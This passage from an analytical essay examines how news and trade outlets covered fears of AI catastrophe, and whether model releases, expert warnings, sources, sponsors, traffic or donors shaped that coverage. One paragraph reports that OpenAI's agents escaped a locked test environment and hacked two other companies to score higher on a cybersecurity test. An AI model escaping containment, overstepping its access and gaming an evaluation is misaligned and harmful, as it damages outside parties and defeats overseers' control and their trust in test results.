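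GPT-3 may not have caused that swing either. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, three days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Within about two weeks, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police. Articles about those decisions would have discussed AI together with racism and police violence, and software that counts negative words would have measured a fall in tone.

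For ChatGPT, Paluch found no reliable change overall. Tone began to rise in left-leaning and centrist outlets and to fall in right-leaning ones, and these trends offset each other in the average. The 30-day window also ended on 30 December 2022, before online coverage grew sharply. A test of d can also miss a sudden change. If tone dropped on the day of the release and then stayed level, the trend would be the same before and after. A 30-day window therefore shows almost nothing for ChatGPT, while a six-month window shows a large change that overlaps with several warnings. GPT-2, which was released with its own warning, was not among the three releases Paluch tested.

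### When a release persuades an expert

The two explanations may describe one chain of events, in which a new system alarms some experts, they warn about it, and reporters relay their warnings. If so, experts who had not warned before should begin to do so after a release and name the system as their reason.

New AI systems persuaded some experts and brought more attention to others who were already worried. Hinton pointed to GPT-4 when he explained why he had changed his mind, and the pause letter called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Musk, Tallinn and Russell had been worried for years, while LeCun and Ng looked at the same systems as Hinton and were not persuaded.

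In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) report on 57 interviews with less famous people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Many interviewees already found the pace of change hard to follow in 2021, and the concern became stronger and more common after the image generator DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT. One interviewee who worked on AI policy joked in 2023 about having trouble "thinking beyond the weekend". Most of this was worry about keeping up, though, rather than fear of extinction. One manager complained that "your skill set becomes antiquated overnight". Only 13 people took part in both rounds, so some of the difference between the years may come from who agreed to talk.

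*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. It classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not about risk. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risks increased much more than pieces on long-term ones. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces and co-wrote two more with authors from industry. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and none of the computer scientists wrote any.

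One of those long-term pieces appeared in the Gothenburg newspaper Göteborgs-Posten on 18 February 2023, more than five weeks before the pause letter. It argued that the leading companies were playing Russian roulette because ChatGPT was only a small step from general AI. The article linked a new system to fears of catastrophe without an open letter to prompt it. But 11 articles are very few, and the absence of computer scientists suggests that the systems did not frighten the people in Sweden who understood them best.

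If the chain is right, the model with two jumps can mislead even when the dates are well apart. The release affects the framing by prompting warnings, so when the model includes both, the release's effect is counted under the warnings and r may come out close to zero. The release would still have mattered, since some of the warnings would never have come without it.

Warnings, rather than the systems themselves, supplied much of the vocabulary. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, found frequent comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2014, and the one-sentence extinction statement mentioned nuclear war. But reporters did not adopt the experts' priorities. *Global Perspectives of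 AI Risks and Harms* found that news in 27 countries showed more concern with present, tangible risks than with the dangers of superintelligence that public figures emphasised.

### From 2024 to 2026

After 2023 the warnings came increasingly from inside the companies. In June 2024 The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported on an open letter whose signatories accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised concerns. The headline was about employment law and safety and did not mention catastrophe. The number of AI articles at the ten technology sites had peaked in May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and Leike resigned, and it fell in June and July. Again, a warning that did not coincide with a release was not followed by an increase in coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 news headlines from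 August 2024 to July 2025, reports rises in coverage in October 2024 and January 2025 that it links to major AI developments. Of the headlines, 18.3 percent were positive and 5.1 percent negative.

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing it down.

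Technology sites reported the request without jokes. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) and Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), in The Next Web, kept close to its text. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, went further than the employees had, though the article explained that they wanted a brake to use if necessary. Outside the trade press, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), in Fortune, described a "slowdown plan", and ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, presented the request for tools as a request for the slowdown itself.

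None of the five headlines mentions loss of control or extinction, although the employees gave loss of control as their reason. Editors had treated the pause letter the same way in 2023, putting the proposal in the headline and leaving the fear for the article. In that respect the coverage fits the earlier pattern, in which a list of expert names led outlets to relay a warning.

The cause is harder to establish, because OpenAI disclosed the breach only seven days before the letter. A picture caption in CNN's story said workers had called for a slowdown "after" the security incident, which readers could easily take to mean "because of" it. The letter does not mention the breach, and its organisers may well have begun before OpenAI disclosed it, since they probably needed more than a week to gather so many names from rival companies.

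The signatories' comments support the idea that experts become worried because of what AI systems can do. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. Stephanie Chan wrote that in ten years of working on AI she had been "surprised again and again" by how quickly it advanced. These are the reasons people gave in public, and some of them may have been worried long before. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason less related to any system. He signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate, much as Tegmark had wanted the pause letter to make people feel safe voicing concern.

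By September, when Jacob Coxon's post went viral, reporters already had precedents for any new warning from an insider. Releases had become just as routine. SAN's writer told readers to open three news sites after the next model launch and expect much the same story on each. Companies now launch models so often that hardly any warning falls in a month without a launch, so warnings and launches are rarely as easy to separate as Hawking's interview and GPT-3 were.

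## Commercial incentives: sources, advertising, traffic and funding

Reporters can cover a new model with little effort because the company supplies a press release, a demonstration and an executive to interview. Publishers also sell advertising and conference sponsorship to these companies, and they need readers. These interests could affect how an outlet writes about catastrophe, regardless of how impressive the system is or how sound the warning is.

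Trade outlets wanted readers and advertisers both in 2015, when they joked about Musk's donation, and in 2023, when they reported the extinction statement soberly. Commercial pressure can therefore explain the change in tone only if it grew or began to reward a different kind of coverage. Commercial pressures also push coverage in different directions.

| Commercial interest | What it rewards | Stance it favours |
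|---|---|---|
| Easy access to industry sources | Repeating what companies' staff say | Relay when executives warn, dismissal when they reassure |
| Advertising, sponsorship and sales links | Friendly articles about products | Silence or dismissal; mockery does no harm |
| Traffic | Striking headlines | Mockery or adoption, whichever draws more readers |
| Donors worried about AI | Attention to catastrophe | Relay, and adoption where donors pay for the journalism |
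| Investors in AI | Confidence in AI | Dismissal |

### Whom reporters quote

A reporter with one afternoon to cover a launch will probably talk to the company that made the product, and perhaps to nobody else. This habit favours good news about the product, but its effect on coverage of catastrophe depends on what people in the industry are saying. In 2015, reporters who called people building AI heard from Ng and LeCun that the worry was premature. In May 2023, they could quote a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that Altman and Hassabis had signed. Relying on industry sources would therefore have led reporters to dismiss the fear in 2015 and repeat it in 2023.

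Research on general news outlets suggests how heavily AI coverage relied on industry. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles dealt with new products, announcements or initiatives, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a summary by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which published the study. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. The summary gives the one-third figure as a share of articles, but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of the different sources cited.

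Brennen connected the pattern to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. General reporters who don't know the field are more likely to need a company to explain it. But coverage that depends on industry isn't always optimistic. Musk, who was both a technology executive and the best-known person warning about AI, appeared in 12 percent of the British articles. The published figures don't show how many of those articles mentioned his warnings and how many were about his car business.

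The clearest evidence on sources and tone is *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), a study of 208 articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles ran from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Three trained coders recorded whether each article emphasised benefits or drawbacks and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product being discussed. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the product.

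| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap is large, but the sources did not necessarily cause it. An article about a new translation app quotes the company that built it, while an article about a wrongful arrest quotes lawyers, and the two would differ in tone whoever they quoted. A better test would compare articles about the same product that quoted different people. Newspapers' own habits also mattered. Of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent still emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists supplied the criticism. In The Wall Street Journal, the figure was 7 percent.

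Four fifths of the 208 articles cited at least one person with a stake in the product, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and the writers who used it were usually criticising hype. Grand claims about AI were usually limited to one or two sentences linked to somebody from industry. Any attempt by companies to spread fear of extinction through reporters in the year before ChatGPT had little success at these newspapers.

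Industry sources were still prominent after ChatGPT's release. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society groups. Barakat also noted that the newspaper called industry insiders "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", and that it usually presented people from outside the industry as sceptics.

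Counting sources by employer does not show what they said. By 2024 someone from an AI company might be promoting a product or warning about it, and both would add to the 67 percent. The small share for civil society also affects both sides of the argument about catastrophe, because reporters who rarely call groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute will hear less about both extinction and bias.

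No equivalent study exists for the trade press. Its reporters probably depend on companies at least as much as newspaper reporters do, since much of their work is product news. Press releases also made up a large part of the AI articles in CSET's collection. Nielsen describes research on news in general that is consistent with this. A review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that most coverage evaluated AI positively and treated it as an economic subject, and a Canadian team found few critical voices in established media. He also reports that technologists complain in private about "relentlessly negative" stories full of killer robots. They may remember the few frightening articles better than the many announcements.

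### Advertisers, sponsors and owners

Companies that sell AI would rather sponsor an article about its uses in hospitals than one about how it might kill everyone. An outlet that depends on their money has a reason to avoid writing about that risk, or to publish somebody who dismisses it. Jokes about Skynet carry little commercial risk because Skynet isn't a real company's product.

VentureBeat's *Transform 2021 Full Prospectus* (2021), a brochure for potential sponsors of the site's AI conference, lists packages costing from $25,000 to $500,000. The most expensive included a full day of the conference under the sponsor's name, a 30-minute talk on the main stage, a seat on the advisory board and nine articles, one guaranteed 15,000 page views. For $65,000, a company could help write the questions for a survey about AI, which VentureBeat would publish as research done in partnership with the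 sponsor.

VentureBeat kept the right to approve talks and articles. But it advertised itself as "the #1 publisher of AI news", so its reporting helped sell sponsorships. A site that sells sponsorships this way gains from writing more about AI, whatever it says about catastrophe.

The five days of the conference covered automation, data analysis, conversational AI, AI on devices, and computer vision. Bias had a small place in the event. The plan for the conversational AI day mentioned removing racial and gender stereotypes from language systems, and sponsors could pay to support awards that included a category for responsibility and ethics. Vendors can sell fairer products, but none in 2021 was selling protection against a superintelligence. Sponsorship may therefore favour a mild form of redirection, towards harms that a better product would fix, but would be unlikely to favour the AI Now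 version, which blamed the companies themselves.

VentureBeat's coverage only partly fits the theory. Its editor-in-chief dismissed Musk's fears in 2017, as one might expect from a site with AI sponsors, but he urged readers to worry about mass unemployment instead. Companies selling automation probably didn't find that message much more welcome.

Contributed posts raise a similar difficulty. VentureBeat's *There's still time to join leading AI and data thought leaders* invited companies to sponsor the site's 2022 conference alongside Intel and Dell, and promoted a guest-post programme offering "neutral, non-vested" articles by technical experts. Experts on AI infrastructure often work for companies that sell it. They can still write fairly, but readers have to trust the editors to have removed any sales pitch.

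Owners can influence coverage more directly, and CNET provides two documented cases. In 2013 its owner, the broadcaster CBS, stopped it from giving an award to a Dish Network device because the two companies were in a legal dispute over skipping advertisements. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that the reporter Greg Sandoval quit and that CBS Interactive's president refused to reverse the policy. Red Ventures, a private-equity-backed marketing company, bought CNET in 2020. Roush (2023), in *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers*, relayed an investigation by The Verge in which former employees said they had felt pressure to change stories and reviews because of the owner's dealings with advertisers.

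Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers* linked the pressure to please advertisers with CNET's use of AI to write articles. CNET's owner, Red Ventures, earned money when readers followed links to buy products or sign up for credit cards, so it wanted many pages at low cost. CNET published 77 AI-written articles without clearly telling readers, and more than half had significant errors. Red Ventures therefore had a stake in AI as a user. Its business model plausibly encouraged favourable reviews and discouraged long essays on the control problem, which offer readers nothing to buy.

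Still, the CNET cases concerned a television recorder and ordinary consumer products. No trade journalist seems to have said publicly that an advertiser or owner changed an article about AI catastrophe. Publications with commercial ties to the industry also ran critical reporting. MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's unflattering profile of OpenAI in 2020, and the next year it listed Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a conference speaker. Outside the trade press, Time printed Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown and its "End of Humanity" cover while Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI, owned the magazine.

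AI companies have since become a source of income for publishers. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) lists publishers with OpenAI licensing deals by July 2024, among them Vox Media, which owns The Verge, as well as Time, The Atlantic and the Financial Times. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), News Corp's deal was worth over $250 million across five years, and the magazine company Dotdash Meredith would receive at least $16 million a year. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had funded Axios' expansion into cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City under a 2025 agreement.

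Nearly all this money arrived too late to explain the coverage of 2014 to 2023. It is also unclear which way the money would push coverage, because publishers have sued AI companies, signed deals with them, or sometimes done both, as the subtitle of Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* puts it. A publisher suing an AI company has no commercial reason to flatter it, though the lawsuit will concern copyright and lost readers rather than extinction.

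### What readers click on

One explanation is that editors run frightening stories because people read them. Paris Martineau of The Information told CJR that lost advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic helped explain "breathless" coverage of chatbots. Short-staffed sites need many articles, and shallow ones are quick to write.

Three anecdotes from 2023 are the usual evidence that fear of AI sells. All three appear in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a Freethink essay by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how journalists cover technology.

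The most famous claim about traffic is Kevin Scott's remark that the Sydney story was among the most-read in the history of The New York Times. Scott worked for Microsoft, not the newspaper, and gave no figure. The story was also about a chatbot's declaration of love, so its popularity shows little about readers' interest in stories of AI causing extinction.

Ian Hogarth said that his Financial Times essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", which discussed the destruction of humanity, was the most-read story on the newspaper's website the day it came out. But some article is the most-read every day, and without the number of readers it is impossible to tell whether the essay was unusually popular or only led on a quiet day.

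The Guardian's figure is the most useful because it compares two features for which the newspaper, the general subject and the period were much the same. Steve Rose wrote in a tweet, which he later deleted, that a feature on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. The headlines were not equally striking, though, since the worst-case feature quoted Yudkowsky saying that "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." One pair of articles is also not enough to separate the effect of fear from that of a good quotation, a better place on the home page or a link from somebody famous.

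Writers talk about their successes, so there are few accounts of frightening articles that nobody read. Averages can mislead for a similar reason, because one very popular article can raise them. If a site publishes 20 articles about AI catastrophe, of which 19 attract 10,000 readers each and one attracts 810,000, the average is 50,000. If the site's product articles reliably attract 20,000 each, catastrophe looks two and a half times as popular, but another article on it would usually attract half as many readers as a product article.

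Publishers could measure the effect properly with headline tests, which many already run. These tests show two versions of the same article to different readers at random, which keeps the date, subject and writing constant. If the version with "extinction" in the headline reliably drew more clicks, fear would be the likely cause. Publishers rarely release such results, and none of the three anecdotes comes from a trade outlet.

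Traffic doesn't explain the change in stance, even if frightening stories do attract more readers. Striking stories draw clicks whether they mock the fears, adopt them or, like the "too dangerous" headlines about GPT-2, raise vague alarm. Jalopnik's 2015 headline about murderous robots was a joke, and it was excellent for attracting clicks. Readers were also interested long before ChatGPT. Slashdot's post on Musk's demon remark drew 583 comments in 2014, more than its post on Yudkowsky's essay drew in 2023. If financial pressure on newsrooms had made the trade press more sensational, its headlines on the extinction statement should have been wilder than those of 2015, but most were plainer.

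Reporters may also have had a personal interest. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, suggested to CJR that ChatGPT received so much attention partly because it had direct implications for journalism. Such an interest could explain a great deal of coverage of AI that writes articles. It would lead reporters to cover present harms to jobs, accuracy and copyright, but would give them no particular reason to write about superintelligence.

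Several journalists told Weiss-Blatt that the alarm came more from the subject itself than from the news business. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed to a lifetime of films about machines taking over. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker thought that people naturally pay more attention to threats, and that AI differs from social media because it might act on its own. These explanations were equally available in 2015, when most of the jokes in the coverage drew on those films.

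### Money behind the warnings, and behind the reassurance

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt traces much of the campaign about AI catastrophe to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community that formed around LessWrong. Her main argument is that wealthy donors from these movements funded hundreds of organisations whose staff supply journalists with warnings, and that journalists seldom tell readers where the money came from. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work.

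Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small group of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. She named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She called Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor, and Fortune noted that the foundation pushed back.

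The total depends heavily on one gift. In posts that appear on a bookmarks page called *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries gave $500 million and $883 million, and that neither included $665 million held by FLI. Adding it brings the totals to roughly $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI's money makes up between 43 and 57 percent of the sum, and most of it came from a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. The totals also measure gifts to organisations rather than spending on publicity or effects on headlines.

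Her argument fits some of the events of 2023 well. FLI organised the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety the extinction statement, and both are nonprofits that depend on donors. If they had not had paid staff to draft the texts and collect signatures, reporters would have had two fewer warnings to relay. Funding can therefore affect coverage without influencing any journalist.

The timing of donations fits less well with the idea that funding drove coverage. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and the trade press mocked the gift. Bankman-Fried, one of the largest donors, lost his fortune when FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. His giving therefore stopped just before coverage of catastrophe became common. Other donors continued, and organisations may have been spending earlier grants, but coverage did not simply rise with funding.

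For a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the donors concentrated on persuading elite institutions, which produced people who went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. Trade reporters would have felt this indirectly, when they called a laboratory or a university and reached someone who took fears of AI catastrophe seriously. Paying to reach a mass audience came later, as when ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube series SciShow that received 1.8 million views.

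Direct funding of journalism also mostly came after 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that The Argument, an opinion outlet founded in 2025, had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. The outlet later ran a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies risk destroying humanity. But the grant was for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", and the Examiner did not show that the donor influenced the review. Donors also fund the Tarbell fellowship, which pays for reporters to cover AI at established outlets, including The Verge. Researchers testing whether donors' money led outlets to adopt fears of AI catastrophe could start with these cases.

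Trade outlets have also given space to Weiss-Blatt's side. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* contrasted the movement's early reputation for buying malaria nets with its later spending on AI, and reported that Bankman-Fried had set out to "earn to give" before he was convicted of fraud. In another Techdirt post, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected to a documentary that placed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she described as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. That comparison flatters her case, which would have been much harder to make with Hinton or Bengio in Yudkowsky's place.

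Her division between optimists who build AI and doomsayers who try to stop them has the same weakness, because Hinton, Altman and Hassabis all built AI. The donors don't fit the division either. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all invested in Anthropic, so some of the people paying for warnings about AI also stood to profit from it.

Investors on the other side have money and interests of their own. Fortune reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, had used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Three months earlier, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed a network of political committees that began with more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI. This was political spending, and it came too late to affect the trade press of 2023. The firm had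 contributed to the debate earlier through Andreessen's essays, which cost almost nothing to publish and received wide coverage because of who he was.

In the trade press of 2014 to 2023, the best-documented payments for articles about AI came from companies selling it. VentureBeat's sponsors openly bought stage time and articles from a price list. Weiss-Blatt's questions about who is speaking and who pays are therefore also good ones for reporters to ask about reassuring claims. In 2015, few articles that quoted Ng arguing against fears of AI catastrophe considered what Baidu might gain from his view, though knowing that would not have settled whether he was right.

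### Is the fear a form of marketing?

In 2023, critics accused AI companies of promoting the fear of catastrophe to make their products look powerful, to draw attention away from harms they were already causing, and to persuade governments to adopt rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. If they were right, the trade press gave the companies free advertising each time it relayed a warning.

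For much of the decade, people who led AI work at companies, including Brooks, Ng, LeCun and Zuckerberg, played down fears of AI catastrophe, and ITIF attacked those fears as a threat to support for AI research. This suggests that fear was not a reliable way to sell AI, since most companies selling AI would otherwise have used it.

Defenders of the marketing theory can reply that fear helps only the leading companies. A company with the strongest model gains if people think strong models are dangerous and governments license them, while a company that is behind, or gives its models away, loses. This fits the line-up of 2023 fairly well, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on one side and Meta on the other. But earlier beliefs could also explain the line-up. Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they were already worried, and the DeepMind founders signed FLI's first letter in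 2015. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in a post that Freethink quotes that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced" by ideas from the site. Weiss-Blatt presents this as evidence of the movement's reach, but it also weakens the marketing theory, because it suggests that many of these people held the belief before they had anything to sell.

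The timing of the warnings does not fit a sales campaign well. OpenAI's strongest warning about a single system concerned GPT-2, which it was not selling. When it began offering GPT-3 to paying customers, Altman called the excitement excessive. It launched ChatGPT without a warning about extinction, and the statement of May 2023 did not coincide with a major release. A company could benefit from a general reputation for building dangerous machines without linking its warnings to a product, but the timing of warnings cannot test that version of the theory.

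In its brochure, VentureBeat offered sponsors the names and job titles of attendees, time with executives who might buy, and a stage on which to present their customers' successes. Sponsors were paying to reach corporate buyers, and a company choosing accounting software has little reason to prefer a supplier who says the technology may end civilisation. When coverage of Sydney frightened readers, Microsoft treated the story as a fault to fix. The story had brought it a great deal of publicity, but Microsoft did not want more of that kind.

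Some people who warned about AI acted against their own interests. Hinton left his job at Google, and Leahy gave up publishing his copy of GPT-2. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI* (2023) pointed out that Hogarth was an investor in AI start-ups when he asked the industry to slow down and accept government oversight. These sacrifices varied, and each is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem. Hinton was 75 and had a secure reputation, so he had less to lose by leaving than a young researcher would have had. An investor with shares in established laboratories might even gain from rules that keep newcomers out. A sacrifice is evidence that people mean what they say, but it doesn't make their forecast more accurate.

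The regulatory version of the charge is the strongest, because OpenAI lobbied to soften European rules while Altman was calling for regulation. But someone who sincerely feared future systems and also wanted to protect current revenue would have behaved the same way. Internal records could distinguish these motives from a cynical one better than public behaviour can. The little that Shevlane and Hao learned from inside OpenAI shows that the company managed its image with some care, but doesn't show a plan to frighten the public to sell a product.
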